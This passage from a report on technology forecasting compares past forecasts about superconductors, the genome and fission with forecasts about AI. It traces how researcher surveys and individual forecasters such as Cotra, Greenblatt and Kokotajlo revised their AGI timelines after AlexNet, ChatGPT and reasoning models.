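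The materials were difficult to use because they are brittle and current passes poorly from one crystal grain to the next unless the grains line up. Engineers took about two decades to learn to grow thin, aligned layers on flexible metal tape, and the tape was expensive. In 2008 a utility on Long Island began using a high-temperature superconducting cable about 600 metres long in its transmission network. Most hospital scanners continued to use the older metal superconductors, which are easy to draw into wire. In 2021 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems used the ceramic tape to build a very strong magnet for a fusion reactor. This use is promising, but it is very different from everyday power lines.

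People were right about the physics of high-temperature superconductors but wrong about the time and cost of putting them to use. Some also hoped for a superconductor that worked at room temperature. The record temperature at ordinary pressure rose quickly at first, but stayed near 133 kelvin for three decades from 1993. Later records came from materials under enormous pressure, which are of little use in a cable. The discovery sped up progress in record temperature, the measure AI Impacts used, but had much less effect on what engineers could build.

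### The human genome in medicine

In June 2000 the public Human Genome Project and the company Celera announced they had drafted the sequence of human DNA. President Clinton said it would transform the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most diseases. In *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science* (2001), Francis Collins, who led the public project, and the geneticist Victor McKusick expected tests for inherited risk of many common conditions by 2010, and gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness by 2020.

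By 2010 researchers had linked many genetic variants to common diseases, but the variants did little to predict who would get them. *Association Between a Literature-Based Genetic Risk Score and Cardiovascular Events in Women* (Paynter, Chasman and colleagues, 2010) combined 101 of these variants into a score and tested it on about 19,000 women followed for twelve years. The score did not improve on predictions from standard risk factors and family history. Common diseases usually depend on a great many variants, each with a tiny effect, so researchers still had most of the biology to work out after the genome was sequenced.

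The cost of sequencing one person's genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $1,000 in the mid-2010s. Doctors now use sequencing to diagnose rare diseases and choose cancer drugs. In 2007 and 2008, researchers comparing many people's genomes found that a gene called BCL11A helps switch off the fetal form of haemoglobin. Fifteen years later, regulators approved a treatment for sickle cell disease that edits the DNA controlling that gene.

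Collins and McKusick overestimated how soon genomics would change ordinary medicine and how much it would do for common diseases. In *Has the revolution arrived?* (2010), Collins cited a rule usually credited to the futurist Roy Amara, that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. His own forecasts fit only the first half of the rule. Even the longer-range forecast he made with McKusick was too optimistic, because the drugs they expected by 2020 arrived mainly for cancers and rare diseases.

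### Scored forecasts

Anyone can find famous breakthroughs that were overestimated and others that were underestimated, so a better test is to count how many forecasts in a whole set came true.

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Richard Albright (2002) had a panel judge the list, and it found that fewer than half of the innovations had appeared by then. In computers and communications about 80% had, and Albright attributed the difference to long, steady falls in cost in those fields.

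A list of this kind can reveal timing errors only where an innovation was expected too soon. Kahn and Wiener were wrong about an innovation that had not appeared by 2000, but they got full credit for one that appeared in 1975, even if they had privately expected it in 1995. They also lost no credit for innovations that they left out.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared the dates in forecasts with the dates of the events and found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. Of the nine features tested, only the forecast's method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would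 happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

This is the most direct evidence against a general bias towards optimism or pessimism, but comparing predicted and actual dates works only for events that have happened. An overdue event is late by an unknown amount. If scorers leave such events out, they miss the worst overestimates, such as fusion power.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, scored forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and rated their overall accuracy as quite high. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than forecasts about physical effects, such as those of weapons. Fye and colleagues likewise found that forecasts about computers and robots did better, though they couldn't explain why. All three studies suggest that people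 forecast information technology better than most other things. But much of that success came from fields where a steady trend continued, so it is weaker evidence of how well people judge a new method that might break the trend.

### The hype cycle

In the "hype cycle", a popular model from the consulting firm Gartner, expectations for a new technology rise to a peak, collapse into disappointment and then recover as people find practical uses. If most technologies followed this path, a forecaster could lower expectations near the peak and raise them near the bottom.

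Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the hype cycle in Gartner's reports on technologies over the years. They found inconsistencies in the reports and no good evidence that technologies regularly pass through the cycle's stages. They still think hype and disappointment are worth studying, but they don't consider Gartner's curve a dependable guide to what comes next.

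Of the five cases, superconductors and the genome fit the curve best. Expectations raised by ZETA peaked and collapsed within four months, but the recovery took decades. Flight initially drew too little excitement, at least in the United States. During a disappointment, forecasters also cannot tell whether a recovery will follow, because expectations fall in the same way for technologies that never recover.

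### Do older scientists resist new ideas?

Rutherford was 62 when he called the idea of atomic power moonshine, and Newcomb was 66 when he wrote about airships. The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific truths become accepted because their opponents eventually die. If he was right, forecasters should give less weight to the doubts of senior experts.

Hull, Tessner and Diamond (*Planck's Principle*, 1978) tested whether older scientists are slower to accept new ideas, using 67 British scientists who were alive when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Those who still rejected evolution ten years later were somewhat older on average, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation in who accepted it. Age would also have been a poor guide in 1939, when Fermi was more sceptical than Szilard about a nuclear chain reaction, despite being three years younger.

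*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened to research fields after the early deaths of 452 eminent life scientists. Compared with similar fields whose leading figures lived, these fields had fewer papers by the scientists' former collaborators and about 8% more by outsiders. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

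This result supports part of Planck's view, but it is about who enters a field and doesn't test whether eminent scientists forecast badly. Outsiders may stay away because a field looks closed to them, even if its leader would judge their ideas fairly. More relevantly for timelines, a field can look short of promising new methods partly because the people who might try them are working elsewhere.

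### Is there a usual direction of error?

The forecasts people remember are a biased sample. People remember Rutherford's and Newcomb's skepticism because nuclear energy and flight succeeded, and they forget most experts who were right to dismiss something. In the same article, Newcomb described an expedition to Texas, paid for by Congress, to make rain by setting off dynamite in the sky. Enthusiasts ridiculed the scientists who called the plan absurd. The scientists were right, but people rarely cite them as good forecasters. Well-known disappointments are also a biased sample, because a forecast attracts attention only if it was bold or came from someone important.

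Whether people seem to have overestimated or underestimated a breakthrough can depend on where its history starts. In 1903, newspapers claimed that an ounce of radium held enough energy to drive a car around the world, and many more premature predictions of atomic power followed in the thirty-five years before fission was discovered. But if the history starts in 1933, the experts look too pessimistic, because they were dismissing atomic power just a few years before that discovery. Expectations were too high again in the 1950s, when Lewis Strauss of the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted nuclear electricity too cheap to meter.

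Scored forecasts reduce this problem but don't remove it. Forecasts made in 1930 could not have included fission, because nobody had thought of it. Studies that start from what people predicted will therefore miss some of the largest underestimates, just as studies of successful inventions miss the failures.

The record as a whole does not justify adjusting forecasts up or down by default. Amara's rule fits the early years of the genome and of superconductors fairly well, but it fails for flight and the fission bomb, where experts expected too little from the start. To test the rule's claim that people underestimate long-run effects, researchers would need many long-range forecasts made at the time of a breakthrough, including forecasts about technologies that later disappeared.

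The five cases suggest two mistakes to check for. People who expected too little of nuclear energy and flight had often calculated correctly, but only for one method, such as firing protons at lithium or building a larger copy of the same aircraft. People who expected too much of fusion, superconductors and the genome had good reason to think the goal was possible, but assumed that an early success had solved most of the problem. Someone judging a new breakthrough can ask which limits would disappear if the method changed, and which problems would remain even if it worked.

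## How did forecasts respond to AI breakthroughs before 2024?

People have repeatedly mistaken early successes in AI for most of the work, with famous cases in the 1950s and the 1980s. In surveys taken after deep learning took off in 2012, by contrast, researchers' average date for human-level AI barely moved for years, then came 13 years closer between two surveys little more than a year apart.

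### The perceptron

In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters a program that could learn, designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. It ran on an IBM 704 computer, and after about fifty tries it could tell whether a punched card was marked on the left or the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the work to lead to a computer that could "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The newspaper also reported a prediction that later versions would recognise people and translate speech instantly.

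Rosenblatt called his method the perceptron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total is above a threshold:

yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > threshold

Whenever the answer is wrong, the program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that favours the right answer. This procedure always finds suitable weights if any exist, but for many problems none do. For example, a perceptron can't learn to answer yes only when exactly one of two switches is on. Each switch alone would have to push the total over the threshold, and both together would then push it even higher. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed such limits in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Networks with more layers can solve these problems, but researchers had no widely used way to train them until the 1980s, and they lacked the data and computing power to make full use of them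 until about 2012.

Phones now recognise faces and translate speech using distant descendants of Rosenblatt's method, so the predictions about those two abilities were wrong mainly about timing. The demonstration was good evidence that a machine could learn from examples. It provided very little evidence about how soon machines would translate speech, because sorting marked cards was about as likely to work if translation was sixty years away as if it was ten. Anyone who expected translation within a few years because of the demonstration shifted their expectations too far.

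### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

An expert system applies rules that programmers have collected from human specialists. In the 1970s researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, which used several hundred rules to recommend treatment for serious infections. When outside specialists compared recommendations for ten meningitis cases without knowing their source, they rated MYCIN's at least as highly as those of Stanford's medical faculty. From 1980 the Digital Equipment Corporation used a system called XCON to work out which parts each customer's computer needed, and estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year.

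In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme that cost roughly $400 million. Its engineers planned computers that would run many steps of logical reasoning at once, hold conversations in ordinary language and translate documents. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading developer of expert systems, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that the United States could lose its lead in computing. The American and British governments soon funded large programmes of their own.

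Expert systems did not generalise. MYCIN worked only within its part of medicine, and programmers had to get every rule from a specialist and keep the growing collection consistent as the facts changed. The Japanese engineers built working parallel machines, but ordinary chips improved so fast that special hardware for logic lost its advantage. The project ended in the early 1990s without producing the conversational computers its planners had described.

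The early evidence for expert systems was much stronger than for the perceptron, since XCON was doing a real job and saving money. People wrongly assumed that a method that worked for ordering computer parts would also work for tasks whose rules nobody could write down.

### How common was extreme optimism?

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". People often quote such predictions to suggest that AI researchers have always thought human-level AI was close.

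In 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces the results: 1% chose ten years, 17% chose twenty, 19% chose fifty and 25% chose more than fifty. These add up to only 62%, so some people may not have answered. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), the majority expected it to take fifty years or more. That was a sensible answer in 1972, and it came from people working in or close to the field.

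Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed this history for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2016, concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later accounts often exaggerate the hype of even that period. After 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The excitement of the 1980s was mostly about useful, narrow products. If he is right, the expert-system boom is a poor example of people shifting their AGI timelines too far, because most of the people involved weren't forecasting AGI.

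Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for a 2012 study. More than a third placed it roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed. The study also reported that experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts, but AI Impacts later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, which Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged. Such collections consist mostly of published predictions, and people who expect human-level AI in a hundred years have less reason to publish a date.

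Surveys of a whole audience could produce very different answers. In 2006, six years before AlexNet, 123 people at a conference marking fifty years of AI research answered a question about when machines could first simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that 41% chose more than fifty years and another 41% chose never.

### AlexNet and AlphaGo

Müller and Bostrom began a poll in November 2012, just after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, and collected 170 replies by the following year. They asked when machines could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040. A similar poll of 35 people at a 2011 conference had a median of 2050, which might suggest that AlexNet moved forecasts a decade earlier.

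The difference more likely comes from who answered. The largest group of respondents, 72 people, had attended conferences about AGI, and their median was 2040. The 29 respondents from a list of the most cited AI researchers had a median of 2050, the same as in the earlier poll. Müller and Bostrom also asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. About 40% of respondents ticked neural networks, fewer than the 48% who ticked cognitive science. Almost a third ticked methods that nobody yet knew about.

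With hindsight, the respondents paid too little attention to neural networks. It is less clear that they should have changed their forecasts more given the evidence at the time. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend in one contest, and few people could have known in early 2013 that the same approach would soon work for speech, translation and games. But there is no sign in the poll that experts changed their forecasts at all.

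In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the computer scientist Toby Walsh reported median forecasts of 2061 from AI experts and 2065 from roboticists. These were later than the forecasts made in 2012 and 2013, although he noted that one might expect earlier dates given the advances in deep learning.

By then deep learning had also produced AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. Two years earlier, Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, had guessed that beating top players would take about another ten years. People had underestimated progress on Go, but whether this should have changed their AGI timelines depends on how much of AlphaGo's method would carry over to problems without fixed rules and a clear winner.

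Two months after that match, AI Impacts and academic colleagues ran the first of a series of surveys, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). They wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 researchers (21%) replied. Respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition is more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's and than this report's definition of AGI. On average, respondents gave it a 50% chance within 45 years.

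Two thirds of the respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first. The survey can't show how much AlphaGo changed their forecasts, because nobody had asked the same people beforehand.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 296 researchers in late 2019, after the transformer and the first large language models had appeared. Their median forecast was that by 2060 machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. Reanalysing the 2016 survey with the same statistical method gave a median of 2058, but for a harder milestone. All else equal, an easier milestone should have an earlier date, so researchers' timelines may have lengthened slightly between the two surveys.

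Forecasts for some tasks differed much more between the two surveys. The 2016 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of writing a bestselling novel by 2059, and the 2019 respondents by 2034. Zhang and colleagues think the transformer may explain this. A much earlier date for the novel can be consistent with a steady date for human-level AI, because a researcher could believe that language was nearly solved but that robotics, planning or efficient learning was still decades off.

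### GPT-3 and the Metaculus questions

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in June 2020. It could translate, answer questions and write simple code when given a few examples in its instructions, although its developers had trained it only to predict the next word. In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey, this time with 738 researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey.

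That one year slightly understates how much the forecast shortened. Someone who learned only that six more years had passed without human-level AI should move their median a little later, because the earliest possible dates have been ruled out. Even so, the change was very small for six years that included the transformer, scaling laws and GPT-3.

Forecasts about specific tests show more clearly that people were underestimating language models. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on four AI benchmarks. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to reach about 13% by June 2022, and it reached 50%. Progress was also faster than they expected on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, but slower than they expected on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately misleading pictures.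 An earlier review of AI questions on Metaculus had found weak evidence that its users tended to expect more progress than occurred. The under-updating therefore seems specific to what large language models could do.

Metaculus has two long-running questions on AGI, which charts and articles sometimes confuse. Both opened in 2020, too late to capture reactions to AlexNet or AlphaGo. The question about "weakly general" AI requires a single system that can pass a version of the Turing test, do well on school mathematics and reasoning tests, and learn an old video game. The stricter question requires a system to pass a two-hour conversation test with expert judges, score highly on exams and programming problems, and assemble a model car. This is harder in one way than AGI as defined here, which involves no physical work, but a system could meet all the criteria and still be unable to do many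 office jobs.

The Metaculus median for weakly general AI fell from the early 2040s to the late 2020s in the spring of 2022, when companies released several strong new models, more than six months before ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues report that the Metaculus median in 2023 was 2039, apparently for the stricter question. Metaculus users therefore reacted to language models earlier and more strongly than the surveyed researchers did, although some of the change may have come from new forecasters joining.

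### Ajeya Cotra's revision

Survey respondents rarely explain why their forecasts change, but Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, explained her own change in detail. In 2020 she published a report on when AI would become transformative, meaning it would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using the human brain as a guide, and when someone could afford it. Her median was about 2050, and in August 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

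| Transformative AI by | 2020 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| 2050 | 50% | 60% |

Cotra calculated that the first change amounts to a likelihood ratio of about three, since the odds rose from 0.18 to 0.54. For 2050, the ratio was only 1.5. Her revision moved a lot of probability from later dates into the 2020s and 2030s, but had a much smaller effect on her confidence that transformative AI would arrive by mid-century.

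She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the top four came mainly from rethinking the problem. In 2020 she thought a transformative system would have to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, because AI researchers working ten times as fast could do ten years of work in about one. She had therefore partly changed the milestone as well as the forecast.

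The lower bar also changed Cotra's view of how much compute training would take. A language model gets feedback on its predictions after every word, which she treated as about one second of thinking. In 2020 she believed that a transformative system would probably have to practise tasks lasting hours to become able to learn new skills efficiently, and that each example would take thousands of times as much compute. In 2022 she still saw little evidence that AI could learn new skills as efficiently as people do, but she now thought that automating AI research might not require it. She therefore gave more weight to the possibility that a scaled-up language model with some further training would be enough. Her fourth reason was that profitable AI products would attract more investment, which would speed up research.

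New evidence ranked lower on the list. Deep learning's continued success shifted her forecast only modestly, because she had already put an 80% chance on scaled-up versions of existing methods being enough. Surprising benchmark results also shifted it, though she was unsure by how much. She also corrected a mistake she could in principle have caught in 2020, when computation was nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed.

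Some evidence pointed toward longer timelines. She had expected companies to find more commercial uses for language models by then. DeepMind had also found in 2022 that training a large model most efficiently takes more data than she had assumed in her report. Since she had set the model's size by comparison with the brain, more data meant more computation. Some readers objected that finding a way to reach a given level of performance with less computation could hardly be a reason for longer timelines. Their objection is convincing unless one is confident that AGI needs a model of a particular size.

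Most of Cotra's ten-year change came from arguments that she or her colleagues could have made in 2020, rather than from a reaction to GPT-3's successors. This suggests that her original median was too late given what people already knew, although not because she had ignored a breakthrough. Later events fit her new reasoning fairly well. In 2026, METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which is the route to transformative AI that she had come to emphasise.

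### ChatGPT and the 13-year shift

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those it contacted.

| Survey | Replies | 50% chance: all tasks | 50% chance: all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2023 survey drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, so the 13-year change in the first date could have come from asking different kinds of researchers. Grace and colleagues checked this by looking only at people who had published at the original two conferences, whose answers were very similar to everyone else's. The change was also too large to plausibly be due to chance.

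The nearer forecasts moved much less. The date by which respondents gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2029 to 2027. For 32 specific tasks that appeared in both surveys, the average date came forward by only one year, and 11 dates moved later. The 13-year change looks so large partly because the combined forecast is very spread out. In 2023, respondents gave a 20% chance by 2031, 50% by 2047, and 80% by 2110.

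Nobody asked the respondents what had changed their minds. ChatGPT is the obvious candidate, but the method behind it was not new. OpenAI had described language models trained with human feedback months before the 2022 survey, and GPT-3 had been available for two years. Researchers who revised their timelines after trying ChatGPT were reacting partly to evidence available in mid-2022. GPT-4, however, was an advance on what was public at that time. Some of the 13-year change was probably a late response to earlier progress, and some was a reasonable response to new results, but the survey data don't show how much of each.

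The revised forecasts still placed mathematical milestones far too late. The 2023 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems worthy of top journals within 22 years, and of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. The proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis came three years later. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider set of forecasts against a later 18-month period and found that most people, including AI experts, had expected slower progress than occurred.

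These misses show that researchers can change a headline date by 13 years and still underestimate AI progress. They don't prove that researchers had misread the evidence of 2023, when language models were still poor at mathematics and reasoning models did not exist. The other dates are harder to judge. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and found that by 2022 and 2023 researchers had moved 15 of them later. The later respondents also expected truck driving, surgery and retail sales to be automated later than the 2016 respondents had.

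AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. In October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still described the results as "coming soon".

### Tasks and occupations

The last column of the table is hard to reconcile with the column before it. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably also do every job. Yet in 2023 researchers expected all occupations to be automated 69 years later than all tasks. The gap was more than sixty years in every wave.

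Different researchers answered the two questions, so hardly anyone had a chance to notice the conflict. The questions also gave different instructions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Picturing a particular job may remind people of obstacles they overlook when they think about "tasks" in general. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggest that some people may have included physical work only when they thought about jobs, or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, even though the question asked when automation would be feasible.

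None of these explanations seems enough to account for a gap of seven decades, which suggests that many respondents had no settled view on the date and formed one in response to the wording. Another difference in wording had a similar but smaller effect. Half the respondents gave the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of arriving, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

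Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the media and others reported the earlier date for tasks far more often than the later one for occupations. He prefers to combine the two questions, which gives a median of 2073 under his method, though he is only moderately confident that combining them is an improvement. Doing so keeps people from choosing the answer they like better, but the average of two inconsistent answers might describe a belief that nobody holds.

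The change in the dates is more informative than either date alone, because the wording stayed almost the same. Both dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, as did the 50% date under each way of asking the question. That is good evidence that researchers as a group had shortened their timelines, though the survey leaves the length of those timelines very uncertain.

### What an average can hide

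Researchers disagreed so much in 2023 that an average is a poor guide to what any one of them expected. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, a quarter of respondents gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, while another quarter gave it more than 60%. For the automation of all occupations by 2080 or 2100, many answers were near zero and many were near 100%, with fewer in between.

AI Impacts combines forecasts by averaging everyone's probabilities for each year, so a change in the average doesn't show how individuals updated. Suppose a hundred researchers give an average chance of 30% for some date, and a year later the average is 38%. They might all have raised their estimates by eight points, which could be a sensible reaction. Or ten of them might have gone from 10% to 90% after seeing a new model while the other ninety ignored it, in which case some probably updated too much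 or others too little.

Seeing how individuals respond requires asking the same people again, which Zhang and colleagues did in 2019 with 49 people from the 2016 survey. The group's combined 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076, although the overall results from the two surveys were almost identical. With so few people, the 14-year change could easily be due to chance, but it is still a reason not to assume that individuals kept the same forecasts just because the average did not change.

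Nobody seems to have followed a large group of AI researchers through the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, so we can't say how many of them changed their timelines, or by how much. There will be better data on how forecasters respond to later breakthroughs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which has begun to answer some of the questions it was asked in 2025 for a second time.

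## How did forecasters respond to reasoning models?

Reasoning models are the best-recorded case of AI forecasters reacting to a new method, because several forecasters published probabilities at intervals and explained why they had changed their minds. Most timelines shortened around the end of 2024, lengthened during 2025 and shortened again in 2026.

### The first reaction

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Three months later it announced o3, which showed how quickly a company could improve such a model. Besides its jump on FrontierMath, o3 raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software problems, from 55% to about 72%, according to Epoch AI.

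Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research saw good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, especially on programming tasks that a computer can check. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he recalls that at the start of that year he gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029, and about a 50% chance by the start of 2033. This milestone is narrower than AGI, but AI that could do all AI research might build AGI soon afterwards.

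Around the same time, 421 people answered a survey about AI progress in 2025. The median respondent expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, whereas the median among researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey was 2047. That gap probably has little to do with o3. The AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited people mainly through X and its own newsletter, and three quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

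Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, by contrast, moved later. In the summer of 2024, he and several colleagues began writing *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress then accelerates sharply. By the time they published it in April 2025, his median forecast for that acceleration had moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The team kept 2027 in the title partly because he still considered it the most likely single year.

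### GPT-5 and longer timelines

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and later that month Greenblatt lowered his probabilities to about 15% by the start of 2029 and 45% by the start of 2033. These changes amount to likelihood ratios of 0.53 and 0.82. As with Cotra's 2022 revision, the odds changed much more for near dates than for distant ones.

Greenblatt had thought that scaled-up reinforcement learning might bring METR's time horizon to eight hours by then. Progress sped up somewhat, but there was no very large jump. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. He thought o3 might have caused a one-off bump, with progress since then closer to its old rate, so he expected the horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years.

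At that rate, it would be four years before AI could complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability. For AI to get there by the start of 2028, the horizon would have to double every 96 days, and he gave that a 25% chance. Even then, he expected that automating research engineering would probably take more than another year, and that automating the rest of AI research would take roughly three to eighteen months after that. He concluded that most ways of reaching full automation before 2028 now involved "some reasonably large trend-breaking breakthrough".

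Greenblatt also considered an argument for shorter timelines. A year of steady, fairly fast progress made it less likely that AI would soon stop improving, which should raise the chance of automation by 2033. He found this reasonable but less important than the absence of a burst of progress.

One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reacting too strongly to a single model. OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run, in which case its modest gains would be weak evidence of what the method could do. This objection has some merit, but Greenblatt based his case mainly on the trend over the whole year.

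Others became more pessimistic too. The date Metaculus forecast for AGI slipped by 28 months during 2025, though some of that may be because different people were forecasting. Wiblin recalls that in October the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said they would take another decade to work. Anthropic was still predicting what it called "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explained why that was unlikely, but gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all.

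### New evidence or a new model?

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, published a new forecasting model at the end of December 2025. Its medians for the automated coder were much later than the date in *AI 2027*, and one reader complained that a four-year delay made him trust the group less. In the project's published comments, Kokotajlo told another reader that the group's medians were already later than 2027 when it published the scenario. His own was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Much of the apparent delay therefore came from comparing a fast scenario with a median forecast.

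The rest seems to have come mainly from rebuilding the forecasting model. The same reader quoted a forecaster's admission in the announcement that he was "mostly just going with what the model says", even though it clashed with his intuitions. Another reader praised the group for changing its conclusions when new data had not forced it to. A better model is a good reason to change a forecast, but a change made for that reason is not evidence about whether reasoning training fell short of expectations.

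| Published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | New data and new inputs to the model |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods, inputs and a stated condition |

Most of the April change was a response to new evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues added results for three new AI models and switched to METR's revised task set, which showed a faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They also noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

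After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also reduced the length of the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to complete with 80% reliability, from three years to one. If the time horizon doubles every four months, this brings his forecast forward by a little over six months, roughly a third of his total change. A single model had made him think both that progress was faster and that less progress was needed. These are separate judgements, and the second depends much more on his impression of the model than on any measurement.

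By August the group had added two ways of predicting when the automated coder would arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. The medians moved about half a year earlier, which the forecasters considered a small change. They had also begun to state that their forecasts assumed development would go as fast as technically feasible, so the shift was not purely a response to news. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But the group acknowledged that its forecasters might have unconsciously chosen inputs that supported what they already believed.

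The group also checked its views by comparing events with *AI 2027* itself. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that pace continued, the scenario's rapid acceleration would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the estimate to 75%. A critic writing for Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. On the group's own estimates, AI was providing only 17% of the predicted boost to AI research. The objection is serious because the scenario depends on that boost, although AI companies' revenue later exceeded *AI 2027*'s prediction.

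### The reversal in 2026

Two months after calling agents slop, Karpathy tried the latest ones and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Claude Opus 4.5 changed most people's minds, and it apparently involved no new method. So more than a year after o1 introduced reasoning training, forecasters were revising their views of what it could do.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured time horizon, at just under five hours. She expected the record to reach 24 hours by the end of the year and gave an 80% chance that it would be above 15 hours. She also gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by then.

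In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revised her time-horizon forecast less than two months after making it. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The 95% range was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of sufficiently hard tasks, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. With ten months left in the year, Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI would fail at half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and she raised her forecast for that month to over 100 hours.

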